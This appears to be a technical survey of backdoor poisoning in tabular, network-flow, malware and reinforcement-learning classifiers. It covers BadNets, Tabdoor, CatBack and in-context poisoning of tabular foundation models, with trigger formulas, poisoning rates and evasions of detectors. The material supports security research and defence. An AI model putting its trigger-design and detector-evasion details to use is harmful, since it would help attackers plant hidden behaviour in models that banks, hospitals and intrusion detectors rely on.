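# Semantic backdoor triggers in network traffic, tabular records and system states

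## What a trigger is when the input is not a picture

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when the input meets a condition chosen by an attacker, called the trigger. On every other input the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Most of the models at issue are classifiers, which take a description of something, such as a loan application, a program file or a network connection, and assign it to one of several classes. They learn to do this from examples labelled with the correct class. The attacker wants the model to assign triggered inputs to one particular class, called the target class. In a system that detects malicious software or hostile traffic, the target class is usually "benign".

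Backdoor triggers were first studied in images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) assumed that a user outsources the training of a neural network to a company and checks only its accuracy on held-out examples. For their first demonstration, they copied some training images of handwritten digits, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a wrong label and trained a network on the originals and copies together. Across all ninety pairings of a true digit with a false one, the network failed to give the planted label on at most 0.09% of the marked images. Its error on unmarked digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the marked copies. Another of their networks classified a real stop sign as a speed-limit sign when a yellow Post-it note was stuck to it.

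Gu and colleagues wrote the trigger as a function P that takes an input x and returns 1 if x has the attacker's secret property and 0 if it does not. Nothing in that definition mentions pixels. A backdoor succeeds when two conditions hold:

- where P(x) = 1, the model returns the output the attacker chose;
- where P(x) = 0, the model returns what an honestly trained model would have returned.

Real models meet neither condition perfectly, so Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) state both as probabilities in *Stop-and-Go*, a study of backdoored driving controllers. The output must be very unlikely to differ by more than a small tolerance from the attacker's choice on triggered inputs, or from the honest model's output on all other inputs. This version also suits models that return a number, such as an acceleration. In *BadNets*, the user checks that accuracy does not fall below an agreed figure,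 which is a weaker condition because two equally accurate models can still disagree about individual cases. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, require near-agreement with the clean model on all clean data.

Experimenters use one measure for each of the two conditions. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or supplied to carry out the attack.

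In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) compute the attack's success rate only on inputs that a clean model had classified correctly, because otherwise mistakes the model would have made anyway would count as successes. Accuracy can also be misleading when one class is rare. On a recording of traffic from a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), both unpoisoned classifiers were 99.9% accurate, yet one missed about 7% of the malicious cases and the other about 11%. The researchers therefore track the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious cases found with the share of alarms that are right.

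### From purple cars to conditions on data

The phrase "semantic backdoor" goes back to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018). The paper's example is an image classifier that labels all purple cars, or all cars with a racing stripe, as birds, without anyone editing the photographs. The attacker can choose a feature that occurs without their involvement, like a car's colour, or one that only they can introduce, like a special hat. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) includes a text example, a model that classifies every review containing a certain name as positive.

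Later papers use the word "semantic" differently. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) uses it for triggers that are meaningful and fall within the normal data distribution, such as sunglasses on a face. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) applies it to natural inputs from outside that distribution, where the attacker secretly adds a foreign kind of picture to an existing class. The two usages are nearly opposite on whether a triggered input should resemble the rest of the training data. Both papers concern images, and the rest of this report excludes image and text triggers.

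For data other than pictures, the closest precedent is the "in-distribution trigger" of Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*. This is a pattern that the environment can produce by itself. Their example is a program that plays the video game Breakout from a state vector, which is a list of everything a controller reads at one moment. Here the list has four numbers: the ball's speed, its direction, its location and the player's location. The trigger could be a particular combination of ball speed, direction and location that can occur in normal play.

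A semantic trigger is a true-or-false test on what the features mean, where features are the numbers and categories the model receives. The test can check for a combination of values in one record. Suppose a bank's model approves any loan application with a term of 36 months, the purpose "car repair" and four years in the current job. Each value is ordinary on its own, and the test is true only when all three occur together.

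A trigger can also be a statistic computed from a group of events. Suppose a network monitor classifies a computer as benign if the computer opens eleven connections to web servers within half a minute and the shortest lasts under a tenth of a second. Inspecting each connection separately would not reveal this trigger, because it depends on the number of connections and the shortest duration among them.

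The remaining form of trigger is a relation between successive readings. Imagine a traffic-light controller that receives the length of a queue once a minute, with a backdoor that activates when the queue shrinks by at least four cars and then grows by at least six. The readings 12, 7, 14 activate it, and so do 30, 25, 33. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines such triggers as comparisons between pairs of readings, for instance d1 − d2 < 20 and d3 − d2 > 10, joined by "and", "or" and "if … then … else". Such a trigger requires a model that remembers earlier readings or receives several at once.

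### One connection, two spaces

All of these tests apply to numbers, and somebody has to produce those numbers. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard vocabulary. The problem space contains the real objects or events, such as packets, files or vehicles, and the feature space contains the lists of values that the model receives. A function called the feature mapping computes the list from the object.

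A laptop connecting to a web server might send 40 packets, receive 38 and close the connection after 2.1 seconds. The packets belong to problem space. Zeek, a widely used monitoring program, condenses them into a flow record, a single line listing the addresses, ports, protocol, service, start time, duration, packet and byte counts in each direction, and how the connection ended. The classifiers that Severi and colleagues attacked do not receive flow records directly. One of their two feature sets groups all connections in a 30-second window that share an internal address and a destination port, then computes counts, sums, minima and maxima for each group.

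Suppose an attacker wants the feature "shortest duration" to equal 0.05 seconds. In feature space this takes overwriting one cell, but in real traffic the attacker has to open an additional, very brief connection, which also raises the number of connections and the totals of packets and bytes. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. Some changes are impossible, because an attacker who can only add traffic, as Severi and colleagues assume, can raise a total but never lower it. The attacker also can't simply work backwards from the desired record to the traffic, because many different packet sequences produce the same record, and some records, such as one with zero packets and 500 bytes of payload, correspond to no traffic at all.

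Pierazzi and colleagues wrote about evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to fool an honestly trained model, but their constraints also apply to triggers. The attacker can make only certain changes, and the altered object must still do its job, look plausible to a person who examines it, and survive routine data cleaning, such as the removal of unused code. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites this analysis as the reason success rates measured in feature space systematically exceed what attackers can realise. This warning applies directly to any backdoor experiment that edits the rows of a finished dataset.

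An attacker can build a trigger from something the sender of a packet sets freely. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, consider it unrealistic for an attacker to change flow records directly, so they use the time-to-live value, a small counter in the header of every packet. They use a replacement trigger, which sets a feature to a fixed value. An addition trigger instead modifies the existing value, for example by adding a regular wave to the data rate. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) builds its trigger from the time between packets, which an attacker can control by pacing the transmission. This leaves volumes, flags and header fields unchanged, but slower pacing also lengthens the connection.

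### Ordinary parts, rare whole

According to Severi and colleagues, a trigger must be easy for the model to associate with the target class, inconspicuous to people and to automatic checks, and possible to insert without making the data invalid.

Which values are valid depends on the data. In network traffic, protocols go with particular ports and packet lengths have limits. For road traffic, Wang and colleagues require speeds between zero and what cars reach on an empty road, and a distance between front bumpers at least as long as the leading car. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) describe a problem specific to tables. Software often encodes a column of categories as several columns of zeros and ones, exactly one of which may contain a 1, so a trigger that sets two of them to 1 produces a record that cannot exist. Tables also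 have no equivalent of an image's dark corner, where a mark can be hidden, because the order of the columns means nothing and each column has its own range and common values.

There is a tradeoff between how easily a model learns a trigger and how plausible the trigger looks. Pleiter and colleagues distinguish out-of-bounds triggers, whose values lie outside a feature's normal range, from in-bounds triggers, whose values each lie within it (typically the feature's mean, median or most frequent value). An out-of-bounds value never occurs in clean data, so a model can learn it easily and clean records never activate the trigger. However, a careful data manager can find the value by sorting the column.

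A common value passes that inspection but creates a different problem. If "36 months" alone were the bank's trigger, the backdoor would activate for a large share of its customers, clean accuracy would fall, and during training the many clean records with the same term would contradict the poisoned ones. Gu and colleagues did not have this problem because they had verified that the bottom right corner was dark in every clean image, so there could be no false positives. With meaningful data, the attacker needs a rare combination of common values. Pleiter and colleagues took the most frequent value of each of three features, then checked that no clean record contained all three.

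If each of the bank's three values occurs in 20% of applications, independently of the others, all three occur together in 0.8%, or 800 applications out of 100,000. Six such values would occur together in about six applications. Real columns are seldom independent, though. Adding "port 53" to "service: DNS" makes a trigger hardly any rarer, because DNS normally uses that port. Values that tend to exclude each other make a trigger much rarer, but the attacker also needs a combination that doesn't look strange, and a clerk may notice a retired applicant who borrows for first-year tuition.

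When the target class is "benign", a trigger's rarity in malicious traffic also matters more than its rarity in benign traffic. A trigger that often occurs in benign traffic does no visible damage, because the model correctly classifies that traffic as benign. Accuracy falls when other people's malicious traffic happens to meet the trigger condition. Berta and colleagues make the related point that, for images, an attacker has good reason to choose backdoor inputs with little or no overlap with the original task.

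In-bounds is a weaker property than in-distribution. It concerns each value by itself, whereas Ashcraft and Karra's term concerns the whole observation. Three ordinary values that never occur together in the clean data are in-bounds, and whether they are also in-distribution depends on whether such an applicant could exist. Ashcraft and Karra expected in-distribution triggers to be harder to detect, since most detectors look for anomalies, but they offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it. (Theorists have gone further and argued, as Høyheim and colleagues note, that nobody can guarantee a model free of backdoors.)

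An accidental trigger is a feature pattern that flips a model's output although nobody planted it. It differs from a planted trigger that goes off by chance, but the two can look alike. Høyheim and colleagues concede that telling a planted backdoor from a bias the model learned by itself takes knowledge of the field.

### What the attacker controls

The difficulty of these attacks depends on what the attacker controls. The least powerful attacker supplies some of the training data but cannot control the labels. This is called clean-label poisoning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls it realistic because anyone can submit files to the platforms that collect malware samples, and antivirus signatures or other outside methods then supply the labels. Since the labels stay correct, the attacker must place the trigger in genuine members of the target class and rely on the model to learn to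 associate the trigger with that class. According to NIST, this typically takes more poisoned examples.

An attacker who can also change labels can use a more direct method, dirty-label poisoning, which means putting the trigger in a malicious record and labelling the record "benign". Høyheim and colleagues suggest that someone could do this by uploading a doctored dataset to a public site such as Kaggle or Zenodo, or by bribing the firm that does the labelling. In the packet-timing attack, the attacker has no access to the model but can write to a store of old examples that the system retrains on whenever it learns something new.

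Whoever controls the whole training process can do all this and more. Gu and colleagues' outside company may alter the data, the learning procedure or the finished weights. Yu and colleagues need a position like this, because a controller that learns by trial and error has no labels to falsify, and the attacker has to tamper with the reward it receives. Two other positions give control over training in a limited form:

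- Code poisoning, the subject of *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, slips the attack into software that the victim runs. The attacker works blind, and an inspection of the code can expose the attack.
- In federated learning, many participants train on their own devices and a server averages the results. A malicious participant controls everything on one device and nothing elsewhere. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised ones to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor, against 400 when the attacker could only poison data.

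Researchers disagree about which attacker to worry about. Severi and colleagues argue that the threat of a malicious outside trainer is fast becoming obsolete in computer security, as firms grow wary of models they did not train themselves. Tajalli and colleagues still include outsourced training among their scenarios, alongside one in which the attacker knows nothing about the model. Høyheim and colleagues note that military users have so little labelled data that they may have to train on public datasets. A firm that trains its own models can learn little from a success rate obtained with full control of training.

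Somebody has to produce the triggered input once the model is in use. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones that require control of both training and test data. That description fits the bright pixel but not the purple car, because any purple car can activate the trigger. Triggers in records, traffic and sensor readings often fall between these cases. A loan applicant fills in the form, and a malware operator shapes the malware's traffic. The attacker in *Stop-and-Go* drives the car in front of the victim, which sets some of the speeds and distances the controller reads, while other drivers set the rest.

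## Experiments on table records

Banks, insurers and hospitals keep much of their data in tables, with one row per customer or case and one column per feature. Most backdoor experiments on tables follow the same plan and work entirely in feature space. The researchers take a public dataset, overwrite a few cells in some of the training rows, give those rows the target label and train a model. They then overwrite the same cells in test rows and count how many of those rows the model puts in the target class.

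In *Tabdoor*, another version of their study of transformers, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2024) explain why backdoor methods for images do not carry over directly to tables. Every pixel in a greyscale image is a number from 0 to 255, so the same trigger value is valid for any of them. A table mixes names, ages and incomes, so a trigger value that is plausible as an income, such as 40,000, may be impossible as an age. Mutually exclusive categories and the arbitrary order of the columns restrict the attacker further.

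Some columns influence a table model's prediction far more than others. Changing one influential column can flip the prediction even if nobody has tampered with the model, whereas changing one pixel rarely affects an image classifier. In many experiments on tables, it is therefore hard to know how much of the measured success rate comes from the backdoor.

### How Tabdoor builds a trigger

The attacker in *Tabdoor* can read the training table and alter a small share of its rows, but does not know which model the victim will train. The attack begins by ranking the columns by how much they contribute to a model's predictions. To do this, Pleiter and colleagues trained five classifiers on clean data and averaged their importance scores for each column. For loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform, the top five columns were the loan's grade, sub-grade, interest rate and term,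 and the borrower's debt-to-income ratio.

The attacker then picks one, two or three columns and chooses a value for each. An out-of-bounds value lies above the column's maximum by 10% of its range:

v = max + 0.1 × (max − min)

If interest rates run from 5% to 31%, the out-of-bounds trigger value is 31 + 0.1 × 26 = 33.6%. For in-bounds triggers, Pleiter and colleagues always used the most frequent values of three columns.

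The table below shows what happens to one invented loan that the borrower failed to repay. The trigger values are those Pleiter and colleagues used for the Lending Club data, in which software had converted grades and sub-grades into numbers.

| Column | Original row | With in-bounds trigger | With out-of-bounds trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Sub-grade | 23 | 10 | 39 |
| Interest rate | 18.25 | 10.99 | 34.089 |
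| Term | 60 months | 60 months | 60 months |
| Label | bad | good | good |

Before using the in-bounds trigger, the attacker counts the clean rows in which grade is 2, sub-grade is 10 and the interest rate is 10.99. If any exist, the attacker can replace one of the values with the next most common one and count again. Pleiter and colleagues found no matches, though they note that rows the attacker has not seen could still match.

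None of the table's 588,892 loans combines the most frequent grade, sub-grade and interest rate. This is a little surprising, because some almost certainly would if the three columns were independent. But the columns depend closely on one another, because the platform prices a loan according to the borrower's credit standing. Most likely, the platform never charged that rate for that sub-grade. If so, the trigger is in-bounds but not in-distribution, and a check of rates against sub-grades would expose it. A borrower also could not produce the trigger by filling in a form, because the platform assigns all three values.

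### How well the fixed triggers worked

Besides the loans, Pleiter and colleagues used a table of 581,012 plots of land, which the model sorts into seven forest types, and HIGGS, a table of 11 million particle collisions in two classes. They attacked three transformers designed for tables (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer), the decision-tree method XGBoost and a neural network called DeepFM. The clean models classified about 95% of the forest plots, 77% of the collisions and 67% of the loans correctly. In almost every experiment, the backdoors hardly changed these figures.

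When the trigger was a single out-of-bounds value, a poisoning rate of 3% raised the attack's success rate to about 100% on all three transformers, even in the least suitable column. Better columns needed far less poisoning. FT-Transformer learned a trigger in one HIGGS column from about 20 poisoned rows, or 0.005% of the training data. Adding a second or third column to the trigger helped a little at very low poisoning rates and made almost no difference above 0.5%.

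The in-bounds triggers also worked but required more poisoning, up to 100 times as much on HIGGS. Each in-bounds value appears in many clean rows with various labels, so the model has to learn to respond only to the combination. On the loan table, FT-Transformer's success rate reached 100% with 1% of the rows poisoned, while TabNet's varied from 84% to 100% over five runs with 2% poisoned. DeepFM's varied similarly, from 81% to 99% with 3% poisoned.

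Part of the attack's success on HIGGS would occur without poisoning. When Pleiter and colleagues put the in-bounds trigger into test rows and gave them to a clean model, it assigned nearly 90% of them to the target class. The trigger changed the three most influential columns in the table, which was enough to move most rows into that class. Ordinary errors also inflate the success rate, because Pleiter and colleagues, unlike Severi and colleagues, did not exclude rows that a clean model already misclassifies. An attack's success rate on a table model therefore means little without a clean model's rate on the same triggered rows.

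SAINT was the hardest of the transformers to backdoor. It compares each row with other rows in the same batch. When Pleiter and colleagues switched this comparison off, the attack succeeded more often and clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

Clean-label poisoning required altering more rows than poisoning with false labels. Against TabNet on the forest table, it took 121 altered rows to match the results of 37 with false labels. On the other two tables, it needed about twice the poisoning rate. It failed against SAINT on the forest table, where the target class had only 6,075 training rows. Even with the trigger in all of them, the success rate did not exceed 75%.

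All the clean-label runs used a single out-of-bounds value. Pleiter and colleagues did not combine correct labels with ordinary values, which would suit an attacker who can only contribute genuine-looking records to someone else's dataset.

### Which columns make the best triggers

*Tabdoor* adapts an attack on loan data that Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) described in *DBA*, though they reached a different conclusion about which columns to use. They divided 1.8 million Lending Club loans by US state among 51 participants in federated learning. Three malicious participants each planted two of the six trigger values in their own data. No participant's data contained the complete trigger, yet it worked better on the shared model than any of its parts. This suggests that the model added up evidence from the parts. A semantic trigger that requires several values at once should instead stay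 inactive when only some are present.

Xie and colleagues chose the six columns that mattered least to a clean model, including the borrower's bankruptcies, tax liens and accounts in arrears, and set each slightly above its maximum. The resulting borrower had 20 bankruptcies and 100 tax liens, which any loan officer would find unusual. They then repeated the attack with six important columns. In both cases, the attackers planted their parts of the trigger once, and honest training then continued. Twenty rounds later, the trigger in unimportant columns still worked on 85.72% of test rows, while the trigger in important columns worked on none.

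The paper's explanation comes from its experiments on images. Pixels in the middle of a picture usually show the main object, so the model needs them for its normal task, and a backdoor there is harder to plant and fades sooner. In the loan model, poisoning also raised the importance of the six neglected columns from at most 8 to between 28 and 82 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Pleiter and colleagues tested every numerical column separately and found no consistent relation between a column's importance and how well it worked as a trigger. More important columns made better triggers on HIGGS and on an artificial table in which all columns had similar distributions. On the loan table, they saw no clear relation across 60 columns, and for SAINT and FT-Transformer many unimportant columns did better than the most important ones. The choice of column still mattered a great deal at low poisoning rates.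 FT-Transformer learned one HIGGS trigger from about 20 rows but failed to learn one in a different column from 20 times as many.

The shape of a column's distribution also mattered. Columns whose values cluster in a tall, narrow peak made better triggers than columns with evenly spread values. Suppose two columns both run from 0 to 100, and the out-of-bounds value is 110 in each. If the first column's values are evenly spread, 110 lies about two standard deviations above the mean. If the second column's values cluster around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, 110 lies twelve standard deviations above the mean. Models usually receive values rescaled to standard deviations from the mean, so the second trigger stands out much more. The worst column in the forest table was the compass direction a slope faces, whose values pile up at both ends of the range, close to the out-of-bounds value.

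The spread of values in each column may explain much of the disagreement. Most borrowers have no bankruptcies or tax liens, so the values in Xie and colleagues' unimportant columns vary very little. Their important columns, such as the outstanding principal and the last payment, hold amounts of money that vary widely, so the comparison changed spread as well as importance. Xie and colleagues also measured how long a backdoor survives honest training, while Pleiter and colleagues measured how few poisoned rows are needed to plant one.

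Neither study shows which columns suit a semantic trigger, because both compared columns using out-of-bounds values. For in-bounds triggers, Pleiter and colleagues always used the three most important columns. Tajalli and colleagues describe an attack by other researchers on models that predict clicks on advertisements. It sets four important columns to their least frequent values, which are still valid, but Tajalli and colleagues were unable to reproduce it.

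### Defences against the fixed triggers

Pleiter and colleagues tried three defences, all designed for images. The first searched for the trigger by setting one column at a time to each possible value and checking whether any value sent most rows to one class. Clean models also had such values, which act as accidental triggers. A high elevation made the clean forest model predict one particular forest type whatever the other columns contained, and one sub-grade value made a clean loan model put more than 90% of rows in one class. The search could find a planted trigger in an unimportant column, but it did poorly against triggers that use two columns, because changing only one of them did not always activate the backdoor.

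Spectral Signatures, which looks for training rows that produce unusual activity inside the model, separated poisoned from clean rows in most cases. It was least effective against in-bounds triggers: the two groups overlapped on HIGGS, and the gap between them on the forest table was narrower than with out-of-bounds values. The method also needs the training data, which a dishonest outside trainer would not hand over.

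The last defence, Fine-Pruning, deletes neurons that are inactive on clean data and then retrains the model briefly. For FT-Transformer on the forest table, it reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 4.2% and clean accuracy from 95.4% to 92.1%. Pleiter and colleagues had to delete half the neurons in the layers they pruned. They knew when to stop only because they could measure the success rate, which a real defender, who does not know the trigger, cannot do.

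### CatBack: one change, different values

*CatBack*, which Tajalli and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, replaces fixed trigger values with a calculated change to the row. The attacker adds the same list of numbers, one per column, to every poisoned row. Because the rows start with different values, no single value or combination of values appears in all of them afterward.

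Adding numbers to a column of categories requires turning the categories into numbers first. CatBack does this by frequency. If a category occurs c times and the most common category in the column occurs c_max times, the category's code is

r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

Suppose categories A and B occur 50 times each, C 30 times and D 20 times. A and B both get the code 0, C gets 20/49 ≈ 0.408 and D gets 30/49 ≈ 0.612. To distinguish A from B, the method adds a small step to one of the codes, so B's becomes 0.01. A lookup table stores the codes so that the attacker can convert them back into categories.

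The attacker now trains a model on the converted table and uses it to calculate the change, called δ. The calculation starts from zero and adjusts δ in small steps to minimise the average, over rows outside the target class, of

−log f(x′) + 0.1 × ‖x′ − m‖₁ + 0.1 × ‖x′ − m‖₂²

Here x′ is the row after the change, f(x′) is the probability the model gives to the target class, and m lists each column's most frequent value. The first term rewards changes that make the model predict the target class. The other two penalise rows far from the most frequent values, first by the sum of the differences and then by the sum of their squares. Tajalli and colleagues say the penalties keep the number of altered columns small. As written, though, the penalties measure how far the altered row is from the most frequent values, not how much the attacker changed it, so they may also reward changing an already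 unusual row.

Two more rules keep the values valid. A number that would fall outside its column's range is set to the nearest limit, and a changed category code is rounded to the nearest code in the lookup table. If δ adds 8 to an age column that runs from 17 to 90, a 30-year-old becomes 38 and an 87-year-old becomes 90. If it adds 0.4 to the category column above, A and B become C, and C becomes D. The attacker applies δ to a random share of the training rows, labels them with the target class, converts the codes back into categories and releases the table. A victim who downloads it sees ordinary categories and can encode them in any way.

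Tajalli and colleagues tested the attack on TabNet, SAINT, FT-Transformer and XGBoost, using five tables: the forest and HIGGS data, a census table of 32,561 people, a bank's marketing records for 11,162 customers, and 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 0.2% were fraudulent. With 1% of the rows poisoned, most success rates were above 90%, and on the forest table they were practically 100% for every model and target class. The poisoned models' accuracy on clean data was generally close to that of models trained without poisoned rows. δ cannot be calculated on XGBoost, so the researchers calculated it on TabNet and used it against XGBoost, where it worked about as well.

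They also compared CatBack with Tabdoor's in-bounds trigger at a poisoning rate of 2%. The two were about equally successful on the three largest tables. On the census table, Tabdoor's success rates were between 2% and 19%, while CatBack's ranged from 93% to more than 99%. Tabdoor's fixed trigger may have failed there because it combines the table's most frequent values, which are likely to occur together in many clean rows. Most people in a census have no capital gains, no capital losses and a standard working week. Such a combination would fail Pleiter and colleagues' check, and a different choice of common values might have done better.

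To test whether a commercial service would detect the attack, Tajalli and colleagues uploaded the poisoned tables to Google's Vertex AI, which prepares the data and chooses a model automatically. The service gave no warning, and its data preparation did not remove the backdoor. The attack's success rates on the five tables ranged from 97% to 100%, and clean accuracy was about the same as without poisoning. The experiment does not show how an attacker would get a poisoned table to a customer or enter the altered values once the model is in use.

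When the attacker had access to only a tenth of each table, the attack's success rate remained above 99% on the three large tables but fell to between 52% and 83% on the marketing records. Retraining the model after the data have changed can also weaken the backdoor. When the researchers shifted the values in a quarter of the columns and retrained, TabNet's success rate fell to 19% on the census table and 24% on the forest table, while SAINT's stayed above 90% on both.

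### How CatBack fared against defences

Spectral Signatures did worse than it had against Tabdoor. Even with settings that Tajalli and colleagues considered unfavourable to the attacker, it failed in more than 75% of cases and succeeded mainly on the small marketing table. Fine-Pruning reduced the attack success rate on FT-Transformer to about 25% or less on the three smaller two-class tables, but the rate on SAINT remained between 65% and nearly 100% on all five tables.

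Two general methods for finding outliers also failed. Isolation Forest, which picks out rows that are easy to separate from the rest, flagged 520 rows of the census table, all of them clean. DBSCAN, which looks for rows outside dense clusters, found 94 of the 520 poisoned rows but also flagged 14,204 clean ones. These results are the study's best evidence that CatBack's poisoned rows look ordinary, because both methods examine the data directly and don't depend on a model.

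The results for two other detectors, Neural Cleanse and Beatrix, are much weaker evidence than they appear. Both calculate a number for each class and report a backdoor if one class's number is unusually far from the median. With only two classes, the median is halfway between the two numbers, so the standard formula gives a score of about 0.67 whatever the numbers are. Four of the five tables have two classes. On those four, eleven of the twelve backdoored models and almost all of the clean models scored about 0.67 with Neural Cleanse. Eleven of the twelve backdoored models scored exactly that with Beatrix, which reports the logarithm, −0.394. Pleiter and colleagues had already pointed out that Neural Cleanse does not work for two classes. Only the forest table, which has seven classes, provided a real test, and both detectors missed the backdoor there too.

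### Is a calculated change a semantic trigger?

CatBack's altered rows look more natural than those of an out-of-bounds trigger. Every number lies within its column's range, every category exists, and two outlier detectors flagged nothing unusual, so by these measures CatBack is a good in-bounds trigger.

CatBack's trigger fits the definition of a semantic trigger less well, because a semantic trigger is a test that one can apply to a row. Anyone who knows the three values that activate the "car repair" backdoor can check a loan application for them. No one can check a row for CatBack's trigger this way, because an age of 38 in the table may be the person's real age or 30 with δ added. The trigger is defined by how a row differs from its original version, and the model receives only the altered row.

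The model can learn roughly where the altered rows end up. That region might have a meaning, such as older people in rarer occupations, but the calculation does not take meaning into account. It treats a category's frequency as if it were a quantity, so adding 0.4 may change an occupation from clerk to farmer in one table and from clerk to soldier in another.

The calculation also produces a δ that tends to make even a model without a backdoor predict the target class. Such a change is itself an evasion attack, and poisoning strengthens an effect that partly exists already. The HIGGS result in *Tabdoor* shows how large that effect can be. The success rates above come only from backdoored models, so they do not measure how many of the rows would have fooled a clean model.

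The altered rows may be hard to produce in reality, because CatBack can change any column, including those an applicant has little control over, such as age. Judging whether a row looks plausible is also difficult, since researchers have no accepted measure of plausibility. Tajalli and colleagues suggest that such a measure should cover both how far each value has moved and whether related columns still agree, and that checking agreement may require a specialist for each dataset. Their outlier tests check agreement only indirectly, and a doctor or loan officer might notice a mismatch that Isolation Forest fails to detect.

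### Models that read the table when they predict

Since late 2025, some of this research has moved to tabular foundation models, which companies can use without training them on their own data. The developer trains the model once, mostly on artificial tables. The user then gives it labelled rows, called the context, and a new row, and the model uses the context to predict the new row's label. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor by altering context rows, without access to training.

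In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested backdoor triggers on two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, using two tables of network traffic. They added a trigger to some of the 2,000 rows in each context, labelled those rows "benign", and put the same trigger into malicious test rows. With ten altered rows, the attack succeeded on one table 96% of the time against TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% against TabICL. On the other table, the rates were 100% and 99.7%. Accuracy on rows without the trigger hardly changed.

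The main trigger used by Nassiri and colleagues set the chosen columns to ten standard deviations above their mean, a mark they describe as deliberately artificial. The result is therefore comparable to Tabdoor's out-of-bounds experiments, where a handful of rows also sufficed. The study includes XGBoost as a control, with a success rate of zero, but the model was trained on clean rows, so this result confirms only that the mark does not work on a model without a backdoor. It does not mean that XGBoost is safer, since Pleiter and colleagues backdoored it with near-perfect success in most of their tests.

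In another experiment, the attacker could only influence which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context. Filling up to 20% of the context with rows that closely resembled the opposite class had no systematic effect, and accuracy stayed above 99%. This attack was meant to cause general errors. No experiment has yet tested whether an attacker could plant a semantic trigger by selecting genuine rows that share a particular combination of values.

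In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) studied a related attack with no trigger in the usual sense. The attacker knows one row that the model will have to classify, for example because it is the attacker's own application, and adds an exact copy with the wrong label to the context. Over 30 datasets, a single copy changed 53% of TabICL's previously correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's, and three copies changed almost all of them. Copies with the correct label changed almost none, so the wrong label caused the effect. Performance on other rows barely changed.

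When trained in the usual way on the same poisoned rows, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, gave the wrong answer almost every time, while a logistic regression hardly ever did. Since ordinary training is also vulnerable, Alparslan sees the new danger in the timing. A poisoned row in a live database takes effect at the next prediction, and the attacker can then delete it, leaving nothing for a later inspection to find. Checking the context for duplicates of the new row before each prediction would catch this attack, but it would not catch a trigger of three ordinary values, because the poisoned rows would need to match the new row only in those three columns.

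## Experiments on program files

An attacker who poisons a table can enter new values directly. But a malware classifier computes its table from program files, so the attacker has to supply files that produce the desired values and still work. Success rates were much higher in experiments that ignored this constraint.

### From a file to a list of numbers

Many security products examine a program before it runs. They compute a fixed list of features from the file and pass the list to a classifier. *EMBER* (2018), the public dataset behind most of the experiments on Windows programs, holds such lists for 1.1 million files, with 2,351 features per file in its original version. A few are direct measurements, such as the file's size, its time stamp, the version of the tool that built it and the number of web addresses in it. Most come from hashing, in which a formula assigns each piece of text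 in the file to one of a limited number of slots, and each feature is the count for one slot.

An attacker can change some features without breaking the program, because a program can carry data that it never uses. Adding web addresses to a file does no harm, but removing one may cut the program off from a server it needs. Similarly, an attacker can increase the file's size but can seldom reduce it. Hashed features are very hard to control because it is difficult to work backwards from the desired counts to text that would produce them. Features also depend on each other. For example, adding a writable section to a file raises both the number of writable sections and the total number of sections.

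The attacker usually cannot choose the labels, because antivirus engines supply them, so most researchers assume clean-label poisoning. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) describes how attackers can get around this by making the engines label harmless files as malicious. To hide malware behind a backdoor this way, attackers would need the engines to label malicious files as harmless.

### Measuring a feature's influence

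In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) used SHAP to look for influential features without relying on a particular classifier's internal workings. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides a single prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. Severi later extended the 2020 approach to network connections with another team.

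Suppose a classifier gives each file a malware score from only two features, the number of web addresses and the version of the build tool. The average score is 10. For one particular file, knowing only the number of addresses raises the expected score to 30, knowing only the tool version raises it to 40, and knowing both gives 90. How much the addresses contribute depends on the order in which the features become known:

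- if the addresses come first, they add 30 − 10 = 20;
- if they come after the tool version, they add 90 − 40 = 50.

The Shapley value is the average over both orders, 35. The tool version adds 30 or 60, which averages to 45. The two values sum to 80, the gap between this file's score and the average. A feature that lowers the score, pushing the prediction towards "benign", gets a negative value. With thousands of features there are too many orders to try, so SHAP approximates the values. Its general-purpose version treats the features as independent, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes.

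Severi and colleagues ranked the features by summing each one's SHAP values over all files. The sum of the absolute values measures a feature's overall influence, and the signed sum shows whether it mostly favours "benign" or "malicious". A feature with +3 in one file and −3 in another is influential but favours neither class overall.

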